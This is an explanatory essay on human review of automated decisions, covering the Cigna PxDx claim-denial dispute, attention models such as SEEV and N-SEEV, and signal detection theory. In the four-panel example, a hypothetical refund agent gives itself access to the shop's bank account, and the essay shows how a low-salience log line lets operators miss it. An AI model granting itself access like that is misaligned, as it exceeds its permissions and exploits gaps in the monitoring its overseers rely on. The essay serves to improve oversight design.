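# How limited human attention affects the review of automated decisions, and how explanations and review procedures are designed for it

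## What reviewing automated decisions involves

In human review of automated decisions, a person judges whether a machine's decision or proposed action is acceptable. Insurers use it for claims, hospitals for computer readings of scans, airlines for automated flight, and software companies for AI systems that write and run code. The operator is the person responsible for an automated system while it runs. The reviewer judges the system's decisions, and is often the same person.

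Reviewing automated decisions only works if people have time to look at them and notice what is wrong. But automated systems produce decisions faster than people can read them, and people overlook much of what they read. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have therefore tried to predict which errors a reviewer will notice, and to design explanations and procedures that direct reviewers' limited attention to where it is most useful.

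### The Cigna case

The American health insurer Cigna has been in dispute since 2023 over how much its doctors review claims that software has marked for denial. In March of that year, ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The investigation, conducted with The Capitol Forum, drew on internal records and interviews with former employees to describe a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. When a bill arrives, software checks whether the procedure code matches the diagnosis code. If it does, Cigna pays. If it doesn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's own doctors, known as medical directors, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects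 it on medical grounds.

According to ProPublica, the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor described clicking through fifty in ten seconds. In two months of 2022, the company's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director signed 121,000 of the denials.

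Cost explains why the reviews were so fast. In a conventional denial, a nurse and then a medical director reviewed the claim, and former executives told ProPublica that this could cost a few hundred dollars. For a cheap test, paying the claim made more financial sense. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would lead it to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denied claim, less than a conventional review would have cost, so Cigna could save money on these denials only because a PxDx review cost almost nothing.

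Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of the denials, for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the blood draw, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

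Cigna rejects this account. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. It said it applied the software to about 50 low-cost procedures, after the patient had received treatment. On a fact page about the process, Cigna stated that the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks and that medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match.

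Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let three of the six plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The other three could not, because Cigna produced unrebutted evidence that PxDx had never handled their bills. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Judge Dale Drozd held that an algorithm's decision does not become the director's when the director merely "pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. At that stage of a case a judge must take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's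 doctors actually did.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, and again denied that it was an algorithm. Later that month, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. On October 30 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of three million people, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that Cigna's opposition be due in January 2027. The parties still dispute how long the doctors looked at claims and what they reviewed.

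### Before, during and after

What a reviewer can achieve depends on when the review takes place. Under prior approval, a decision has no effect until a person consents to it. PxDx is an example, because although the treatment is over, the denial does not go out until a doctor signs it. AI coding agents also use prior approval when they ask a programmer's permission to run a command. In monitoring, a person watches the system at work and steps in when something goes wrong, as a pilot does with an autopilot. In auditing, a person examines decisions that have already taken effect, to reverse them or to correct the system. The outside doctor who read van Terheyden's record was doing a small audit.

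Prior approval can prevent harm, but the system has to wait for the reviewer, and a growing queue puts constant pressure on the reviewer to hurry. Monitoring lets the system run at its own pace, but the operator must spot an error between its first sign and its consequences, which may be seconds apart. An auditor has no such deadline and can choose which cases to read, but comes too late to correct anything irreversible. Organisations often combine these forms, as Cigna does with sign-off followed by appeals, though a later review adds little if very few cases reach it.

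### What it costs to read everything

Suppose an automated system makes 50,000 decisions a day and 500 of them are bad, meaning wrong or harmful. The base rate of bad decisions is then 1%. The hit rate is the share of bad decisions that reviewers catch, out of those they are shown. If they see everything and their hit rate is 50%, they catch 250. The false-alarm rate is the share of good decisions they object to. At 2%, they object to 990 of the 49,500 good decisions, so about four in five of their objections are mistaken. Either rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who objects to everything has a perfect hit rate and one who approves everything has no false alarms.

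Reading all 50,000 decisions at two minutes each would take about 1,667 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 208 people, with no breaks or second opinions. At 1.2 seconds each, two people could do it in a shift. The two-minute figure is an assumption. It is generous for some insurance claims and far too short for a long change to a computer program, but at this volume full review would take a lot of staff time at any plausible figure. An organisation instead has a review budget, which is the number of decisions its reviewers can check or the number of hours they can spend checking.

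An explanation can help reviewers check more decisions in the time they have, provided that checking it is faster than working through the case from the beginning. An explanation here means information given with a decision to help a person judge it, such as the rule the system applied or the evidence behind its answer. For a PxDx denial, the explanation is a mismatch between two codes, plus the coverage policy that makes the mismatch matter. A decision can still be wrong when its explanation is true. For example, van Terheyden's records may well have shown no earlier deficiency, but his doctor found one through the test.

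Reviewers can instead read fewer decisions and choose them well. This matters even more for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and decide what to do as they go. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) treats overseeing them as a problem of allocating attention, whereas conventional software organised oversight around commands.

### Reach and hit rate

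However an organisation spends its budget, a bad decision has to pass two tests before anyone catches it. It must come before a reviewer, and the reviewer must notice that it is bad. Hence

share of bad decisions caught = share that reaches a reviewer × hit rate

If 60% of bad decisions reach a reviewer and reviewers notice half of those, they catch 30%. Of the 500 bad decisions in the example, 300 reach a reviewer and reviewers catch 150. Of the 350 they miss, 200 never reached a reviewer, though better selection might have sent them to one. Reviewers looked at the other 150 without noticing the problem, so catching those would take more time, a clearer display or a better explanation.

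The product can never exceed the smaller of its two factors. Flawless reviewers would still catch only 60% of the errors here, and sending every decision to the existing reviewers would raise the total to 50% at most. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because with a fixed budget, reviewers who get more cases have less time for each. If reviewing every decision cut the hit rate from 50% to 25%, the share of errors caught would fall from 30% to 25%.

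The equation is exact if the hit rate is measured on the same decisions that reach reviewers. A rate measured on easy test cases will overstate what reviewers catch at work.

At Cigna, every PxDx denial required a doctor's signature, so all the wrongful ones reached a doctor, and the share caught at that stage was the doctors' hit rate. That rate is unknown, because neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's replies include a count of wrongful denials that the doctors stopped. The average time per claim is only indirect evidence of the hit rate, though an average of 1.2 seconds would be strong evidence that it was low. If the software pays 94% of claims automatically, no doctor reviews the ones it pays by mistake.

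### What the reviewer needs

The difficulty predates current AI. Engineers still cite "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers regard human operators as unreliable and so automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for long when almost nothing happens on it. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice and control tends to return to the operator when conditions are unusual.

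Bainbridge also argued that if engineers installed a computer because it decides better than a person, or weighs more factors in less time, the operator cannot verify its decisions by repeating them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This part of the argument fits a flight computer better than PxDx, because a doctor with the patient's file could easily make better decisions than a table of codes. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors were competent to check the decisions but didn't have the files or the time to do so.

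Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) examine what makes a human reviewer effective in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has authority to influence its operation or effects. They see its main purpose as reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if four conditions hold.

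- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives none, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores by default.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can choose that action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.
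- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, so an effective reviewer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If an organisation appoints a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame, but the reviewer lacks the power, knowledge or attention to prevent an error, then on this account the reviewer is not morally responsible for it.

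The two sides in the Cigna dispute disagree over most of these conditions. On paper the doctors had causal power, since a denial needed their approval. The main disagreement is over their epistemic access. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic facts about the patient, while Cigna maintains that the codes and the coverage policy were enough. If doctors did sign fifty denials in ten seconds, their self-control is doubtful. The two sides also differ on the doctors' intentions. ProPublica found that medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, and Cigna replies that they have no incentive to deny claims. Even if a scorecard for speed doesn't make doctors want to deny claims, it gives them a reason not to examine each one carefully.

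## Where operators look and what they overlook

Someone monitoring an automated system usually has several displays and can look closely at only one at a time. To catch an error, they must first look at the right display soon enough. Since the 1960s, psychologists and engineers have built mathematical models of how people divide their gaze among displays and which events they miss. Most of this work concerns aircraft cockpits.

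### Senders's sampling model

The psychologist John Senders proposed that a practised observer looks at each instrument about twice as often as the fastest component of its signal repeats. He based this on the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from signal processing. To reconstruct a varying signal from separate readings, one must take readings at least that often. The frequency of the fastest component is the signal's bandwidth, W, measured in hertz (cycles per second), so the proposed rate is 2W. An observer would look at an instrument with a bandwidth of 0.5 Hz about once per second.

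In 1964 he tested the idea on five students, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The pointers moved irregularly, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz, and Senders filmed the students' eyes. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, give the line that best fitted his data:

glances per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

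The correlation between a dial's speed and how often the students looked at it was 0.98. On the fitted line, the students looked at the slowest dial about once every four seconds and at the fastest about 1.6 times a second. The result cast doubt on an earlier study of 40 pilots landing aircraft, which had concluded that pilots look most often at the instruments that matter most. The pilots may instead have looked most often at the instruments with the fastest pointers, but nobody could check because the earlier researchers had not recorded what the instruments showed.

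Senders's later experiments with six dials fitted the theorem less well. Glances still rose with bandwidth, but the line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. The fastest dial had sixteen times the bandwidth of the slowest but got only about 2.4 times as many glances. Senders suspected that people forgot where the slow pointers were and went back to check.

Eisma and his co-authors repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got almost the same line. They also recorded the pointers' positions alongside the eye movements, which Senders could not do. The students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, so they were not looking on a fixed timetable. Fast-moving pointers also drew their gaze. The slope of the line depended on the layout: it was 1.00 with the fastest dials in the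 middle of the screen and 0.44 with those dials in the corners. Even in this simple task, the students pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time.

*Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested whether people used peripheral vision to notice fast-moving pointers before looking at them. In the study, 33 students did the same task, half the time with a window that followed their gaze and hid all the other dials. Without peripheral vision, the slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095 and the share of crossings detected fell from 47% to 31%. Much of what had looked like learned expectation was therefore a response to movement at the edge of vision. These trials lasted only a minute each, and people with many hours of practice, like Senders's students, might rely less on such cues. But operators get no such cue when a fault causes no movement on the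 screen.

### The SEEV model

Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, and his colleagues built a broader model in which bandwidth is one influence among four. They named it SEEV after them:

- Salience: how strongly an area of the display stands out from its background.
- Effort: how far the eyes or head must move to reach it.
- Expectancy: how often the person expects something new there, which is where Senders's bandwidth comes in.
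- Value: how much it matters to see what happens there.

Salience, expectancy and value attract looks, and effort discourages them. In its usual form the model is a weighted sum:

attraction = s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value

The modeller chooses the weights s, f, x and v. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) describes how to set the other terms. Salience comes from a computer model of visual contrast, effort is proportional to the distance between displays, and expectancy depends on how often the display changes. Value is the priority of a task multiplied by the relevance of the area to that task. An altimeter has a high value because it is directly relevant to keeping a safe height, which is a high priority.

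Some of these numbers are judgements that modellers tune. For one simulated cockpit, Wickens and his co-authors rated expectancy and value on a scale from 0 to 1. They set both at 0.7 for the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level and at 0.3 for the view out of the window. They chose these settings because the simulated pilot then divided its gaze much as real pilots had in flight simulators.

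SEEV predicts well how operators divide their looking time. It accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots of light aircraft looked at each area. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual looking in an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. However, both results are based on shares of time averaged over long stretches of mostly routine flight, and a pilot who divides their time sensibly on average can still be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong.

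### From looking to noticing

Wickens's group extended SEEV to predict how many eye movements a person will make before looking at a new event, and called the extension N-SEEV, with N for noticing (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, *N-SEEV*, 2009). A computer simulation moves an imaginary eye around the display according to SEEV, making two fixations (pauses on one spot) per second. The modeller then makes an event appear, with its own salience, expectancy and value, and the simulation records how long the eye takes to reach it. Repeating this a thousand times gives a spread of noticing times. If the eye has not reached the event within 7.5 seconds, the run counts as a miss.

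The researchers first compared N-SEEV with an experiment in which people had to notice changes in the small indicators that show what an autopilot is doing. They adjusted the model until it fitted that experiment. Its predictions then correlated above 0.95 with the actual noticing times and miss rates across conditions, but the adjustment makes these correlations weaker evidence of the model's accuracy.

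In 25 flight-simulator studies where something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft entering the runway, pilots missed 32% of these events on average. They missed 50% of events outside the window when nothing had gone wrong before, but only 23% when an earlier failure had alerted them. Pilots who flew with a "highway in the sky", a three-dimensional picture of the path ahead that tends to hold the gaze, missed 55% of the most surprising outside events, compared with 33% for pilots without it.

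The model's predicted miss rates for six conditions, arranged in three pairs, correlated 0.73 with the actual rates. Every prediction was within 14 percentage points, and in each pair the condition predicted to have more misses did have more. These results are encouraging but not strong evidence, because with only six points a correlation this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The 7.5-second limit had no firm theoretical basis, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge keeping it partly because it best fit these same data. The model also understated the effect of surprise. The actual gap between first and later failures was 2.7 times the predicted gap, though this may be partly because more of the first-failure studies used the highway display.

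N-SEEV therefore seems better suited to comparing two designs than to forecasting a miss rate. The researchers used it to examine procedures planned for future air traffic. The model predicted that a pilot flying alone who had to watch a traffic display to keep their distance from other aircraft would miss 52% of very surprising events outside, and 83% if they were also dealing with an engine failure.

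### A screen with four panels

Suppose an operator supervises AI agents that handle refunds for an online shop. The screen has four panels: a scrolling feed of the agents' actions, a queue of refunds awaiting approval, a set of performance charts, and a log of changes to the agents' permissions. The log is in small grey type in a far corner. The invented scores below use a scale from 0 to 1, and all four weights are 1. Dividing each panel's attraction by the total of 5.0 gives its predicted share of the operator's gaze.

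| Panel | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attraction | Share of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity feed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Approval queue | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Performance charts | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Permissions log | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6% |

The permissions log has the highest value of anything on the screen, but the operator looks at it least. When one agent gives itself access to the shop's bank account, a grey line appears in the log. The line doesn't flash or move, so it doesn't catch the operator's eye, and the log changes so rarely that the operator isn't in the habit of checking it. The operator would care a great deal about this line, but they can't know it matters until they read it, so only the value they attach to the log in general can draw their gaze there.

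At two fixations per second, the operator makes 15 fixations in 7.5 seconds. If each one independently has a 6% chance of landing on the log, the operator has about a 40% chance (0.94 to the power of 15) of not looking at the log in that time. This rough estimate treats fixations as independent, whereas N-SEEV simulates the path of the eye. The line stays in the log, so the operator may find it later, but by then the agent may have used its new access.

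Moving the log next to the approval queue would help. If this cuts effort from 0.8 to 0.1, the log's attraction rises to 1.0, its share of looking rises to about 18%, and the chance of a miss drops to about one in twenty. Making new entries flash could also help, but less reliably. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that operators can still miss a salient alert, depending on their task and the rest of the display. For example, a flashing line stands out less beside a constantly moving feed.

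Some modellers multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them. The log's attraction then becomes 0.1 − 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is below zero, so the model predicts that the operator will never look at it. Multiplying makes value count for little where people expect nothing, whereas the additive formula predicts that they will keep checking an important place even if nothing ever happens there. The predictions differ most for rare and serious events, which a supervisor most needs to catch.

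### Looking without seeing

People can look straight at something and not see it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. N-SEEV does not account for this, because it counts an event as noticed once the eye reaches it in time. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) demonstrated inattentional blindness in experts. In the study, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

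If the four who reported the gorilla also looked at it, then 16 of the 24 did. A model that equates looking with noticing would have predicted eight misses instead of 20. The chance of noticing is really a product:

chance of noticing = chance of looking × chance of recognising what is there

SEEV and N-SEEV estimate the first factor. Their predicted miss rates will be too low wherever the second is well below 1.

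The experiment suggests that searching hard for one kind of problem can make people miss another. For example, a reviewer who is checking refunds for wrong amounts may not notice that a refund for the right amount is going to the wrong person. The experiment does not show how often radiologists miss cancers, because they were looking for small white nodules and nobody had asked them to look for gorillas.

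### Timing a vehicle's explanations

Designers have used SEEV to decide when to give people information as well as where to put it. In *Efficiently Explained*, Bairy and Fränzle (2024) consider a self-driving car that stops at a green light to let an emergency vehicle pass. Explaining the stop before the passenger knows that a junction is coming is wasted effort, but if the car waits too long, the passenger will already have started looking around for the reason.

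Their version of the model multiplies expectancy by value:

probability of attention = salience − effort + expectancy × value

Salience, effort and value stay constant in this short scene, but expectancy rises with each second that passes without an explanation, so the passenger becomes steadily more likely to start searching. Bairy and Fränzle assign a mental load to each possibility: 0.4 for a second of searching, 0.2 for a second without searching, 0.3 for taking in the explanation, and 0.1 for each second afterwards. An algorithm then works backwards from the event, second by second, to find the timing of the explanation that gives the lowest expected total load.

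When an event is between 5 and 15 seconds away, the best time to explain it is three seconds before it happens. When it is 16 seconds or more away, two explanations work better, one near the start and one three seconds before the event. An explanation takes up attention, but so does searching for a reason when none is given, so a designer has to weigh one against the other. The timings depend on how much attention each is assumed to take. Bairy and Fränzle describe those amounts as educated guesses, and they had not yet tested the timings on passengers.

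### Directing a supervisor of several robots

A model that can predict where people look might also be used to work out where they should look. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tried this with a simulated search-and-rescue mission in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*. An operator had eight minutes to send robots into a building to collect 22 tokens, and could deal with only one robot at a time. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

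In a first study, 16 people each managed teams of two, four, six and eight robots. They scored best with four to six. With eight, most people sent in more robots than they could look after and then failed to get them all out in time, though they could have left two idle.

The researchers used data from these sessions to build a simulation with four parts: what happens to a robot while the operator attends to it, what happens while the operator neglects it, how long the operator takes to choose the next robot, and which robot they choose. They kept the first three fixed and used an algorithm to search for a better rule for choosing the next robot. The new rule ranked the robots' possible states by priority for each minute of the mission. The simulation predicted that operators who followed it with eight robots would score nearly three points more.

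Twelve new participants then managed eight robots in three modes. In manual mode they chose each robot themselves, in guided mode the computer highlighted its recommendations, and in automatic mode it chose for them. The average score was lowest in automatic mode, but scores did not differ significantly between modes.

The prediction failed mainly because the rule changed how people worked. In automatic mode, participants spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than people had in the first study, apparently because they had to work out what was going on with a robot they had not chosen. When the researchers put the longer times into the simulation, its predictions matched the results. A computer upgrade had also thrown off the original forecast by making the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut one part of the task from 20 seconds to 15.

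Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators rather than dictate to them. Eight of the 12 participants liked guided mode best, and some said it had pointed them to robots they would otherwise have missed. Yet it did not measurably raise their scores, and participants found automatic mode least demanding. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. It shows more clearly that switching is difficult, because operators keep track of a system partly by choosing what to look at next, and they need time to understand an unfamiliar case when they are sent to one.

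### Guidance that follows the eyes

A system can also track where the operator is looking and step in only when they overlook something. In *Attention Guidance Agents with Eye-tracking*, Durant, Wilkins and colleagues describe ICUa, a program they built to do this in a simplified cockpit task. The user has to reset lights and scales, keep a drifting target centred, and keep fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off. A separate software agent monitors each task and, when the task needs attention, can highlight that part of the screen and draw an arrow at the point where the user is looking. The researchers first tried this on simulated users.

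Wilkins, Durant and colleagues (2024) then tested the guidance with real people in *Measuring user response to attention guidance using the Integrated Cognitive User assistance* system. Twenty-four people did easy and difficult versions of the task, with and without guidance, in three-minute trials. Guidance appeared once a task had been in failure for two seconds and disappeared when the user looked at it. Eye-tracker failures left 13 people for the main comparison. In the difficult version, their tasks were in failure for an average of 72 seconds without guidance and 67 seconds with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guidance also did not clearly change where they looked.

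The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. But the prompts often stayed on the screen for several seconds, which suggests that people were ignoring them even though the arrow appeared exactly where they were looking. They were already busy with another task, and perhaps reasonably wanted to finish it.

### Why text is different

All of these models work best when a person can recognise a problem at a glance, as when a pointer crosses a line. But reviewers of automated decisions mostly read text, such as claims, case notes, computer code and the logs of AI agents, and the models don't account for most of the work this involves.

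In SEEV, effort means the effort of moving the eyes. Text takes more effort to understand than to scan, and that effort depends on the reader's knowledge as well as the display. If the disputed figure of 1.2 seconds per claim is right, Cigna's doctors had time for about two fixations on each denial. Under N-SEEV, each claim could still count as noticed, even though two fixations are too few to judge whether a patient needed a test.

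Value is also hard to assign to text. A modeller can give a whole panel a score, but the importance of a sentence often becomes clear only once someone has read it. "Updated the sharing settings" may record a routine chore or a serious leak, depending on which file the agent shared and with whom. Both versions can look the same, so salience is no guide either. Sometimes the error lies only in a conflict between two lines several pages apart, and a reviewer could look at both and still miss it. Similarly, recordings of programmers' gaze during code review can show which lines they looked at but not whether they understood them.

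Researchers could add reading time and difficulty to a model like SEEV, but they would have to estimate both for each passage and each reader. Even without these estimates, the models can still help a designer judge whether a reviewer is likely to open a log or look at a warning in time. They cannot predict whether someone who reads the log will realise that the agent has done something wrong.

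## Why rare errors are missed, and more so in long sessions

A reviewer who looks at a decision still has to judge whether it is bad, often on unclear evidence. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, is a mathematical model of such judgements. It separately measures how well a person can tell bad decisions from good ones and how much evidence they want before they object. Both affect the hit rate, which is the share of bad decisions the person catches. The distinction helps explain why people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It is also central to a long dispute about why they miss more as a session goes on.

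### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that the reviewer's suspicion of each decision can be placed on a single scale. For good decisions, suspicion follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For bad decisions, the distribution has the same spread but a higher mean, d′ (read "d prime"), which is the reviewer's sensitivity. The smaller d′ is, the more the two distributions overlap, and the more often a good decision seems more suspicious than a bad one.

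The reviewer objects whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off, k. It follows that

hit rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A researcher who has measured the two rates can work backwards with the inverse of Φ, written z:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion, c, is the cut-off measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so k = d′/2 + c. A reviewer with a positive c is conservative and wants strong evidence before objecting, while one with a negative c is liberal and objects readily.

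The reviewers in the earlier example, who caught 50% of bad decisions and objected to 2% of good ones, have a d′ of about 2.05 and a c of about 1.03. If they became more suspicious, they would catch more errors but also object to more good decisions. Only a higher d′ can improve both rates at once. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check recommendations, points out that a single accuracy score cannot show whether d′ or c has changed.

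### The best criterion for a given base rate

Where a reviewer should set the criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. If correct judgements cost nothing, the reviewer should object whenever approving has the higher expected cost. This happens when the impression is more than β times as likely to come from a bad decision as from a good one, where p is the base rate and

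β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With the two normal curves above, the best criterion is c = ln β ÷ d′. The table gives the results for an ideal reviewer whose d′ is 2.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 times a false alarm | 0.34 | 74.5% | 9% |

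The reviewer is equally able to tell good decisions from bad ones in all three rows. When the base rate drops from 50% to 1%, the best hit rate drops from 84% to about 10%. Among 50,000 decisions with 500 bad ones, this reviewer catches 49 errors and raises 24 false alarms. A reviewer who kept the criterion used at the 50% base rate would catch 421 errors but wrongly object to about 7,850 good decisions, so the low hit rate reflects how rare errors are, even though it looks like negligence.

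If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best hit rate rises to about 75%. The reviewer then catches 372 errors and raises about 4,450 false alarms, or about twelve for every error caught. An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch rare errors has to tolerate mistaken objections on this scale and pay someone to resolve them. Its reviewers also need a reason to weigh misses and false alarms as it does. If an objection means extra paperwork and nobody traces a miss back to the person who approved it, the reviewer is better off approving nearly everything.

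Better evidence eases the trade-off between misses and false alarms. If the two are weighted equally and the base rate of errors is 1%, raising d′ from 2 to 3 increases the ideal hit rate from 10% to 49%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.12%.

### Searching for rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being another word for base rate. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013) note in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* that false alarms in this experiment were negligible.

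Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 sets of breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a summary on a health-management website, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Cancer was rarer in the clinic, but the two settings also differed in that no patient's care depended on the session. Image quality cannot explain the gap, because the X-rays were the same.

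The rarity of each kind of error also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference. A refund reviewer could face the same difficulty. Even if 1% of refunds are bad, most may be bad in familiar ways, and a new kind of fraud may appear only once in ten thousand cases.

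Most of the evidence suggests that the low-prevalence effect comes from a change in the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion.

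Searchers also have to decide when to stop looking. Caruso and colleagues describe a model with two thresholds, one for calling an item a target and one for giving up the search. When targets are rare, people may lower the threshold for giving up and stop sooner. A reviewer who stops halfway through a long log will miss an error on the last page, even if they readily flag the errors they see.

### Slips and wandering thoughts

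Some misses are slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people search groups of photographed objects for a tool. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their answer to the previous picture. The two groups missed these shares of the tools:

| Pictures containing a tool | No correction allowed | Correction allowed |
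|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group missed 27% of the rarest tools at first, then corrected well over half of these misses themselves. They had seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly after a long run of pictures without one. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity might not be a general cause of missed targets.

Later experiments went against that conclusion. With realistic X-ray images of luggage, in which weapons are harder to spot, people still missed a larger share of weapons when weapons were rare, even if they could correct their answers. An undo button, or a short delay before an approval takes effect, helps only reviewers who quickly realise they have made a mistake. Such slips are probably most common in very fast work, since Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per picture on average.

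Other misses may happen because people are thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when they said their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for this, knowing how often the T appeared did little to improve predictions of who would miss it. They concluded that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the low-prevalence effect.

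That conclusion may be too strong. The groups clearly differed only on searches where a T was present, when the group with rare targets reported more mind wandering. Participants did not know in advance whether a display would contain a T, so what happened during the search may have influenced their answers. For example, someone who has just found a T is likely to say they were concentrating.

### The vigilance decrement

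People also become worse at detecting errors during long sessions. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial whose hand moved in regular steps, and report whenever it jumped two steps at once. As Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*, people noticed fewer of the double steps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect.

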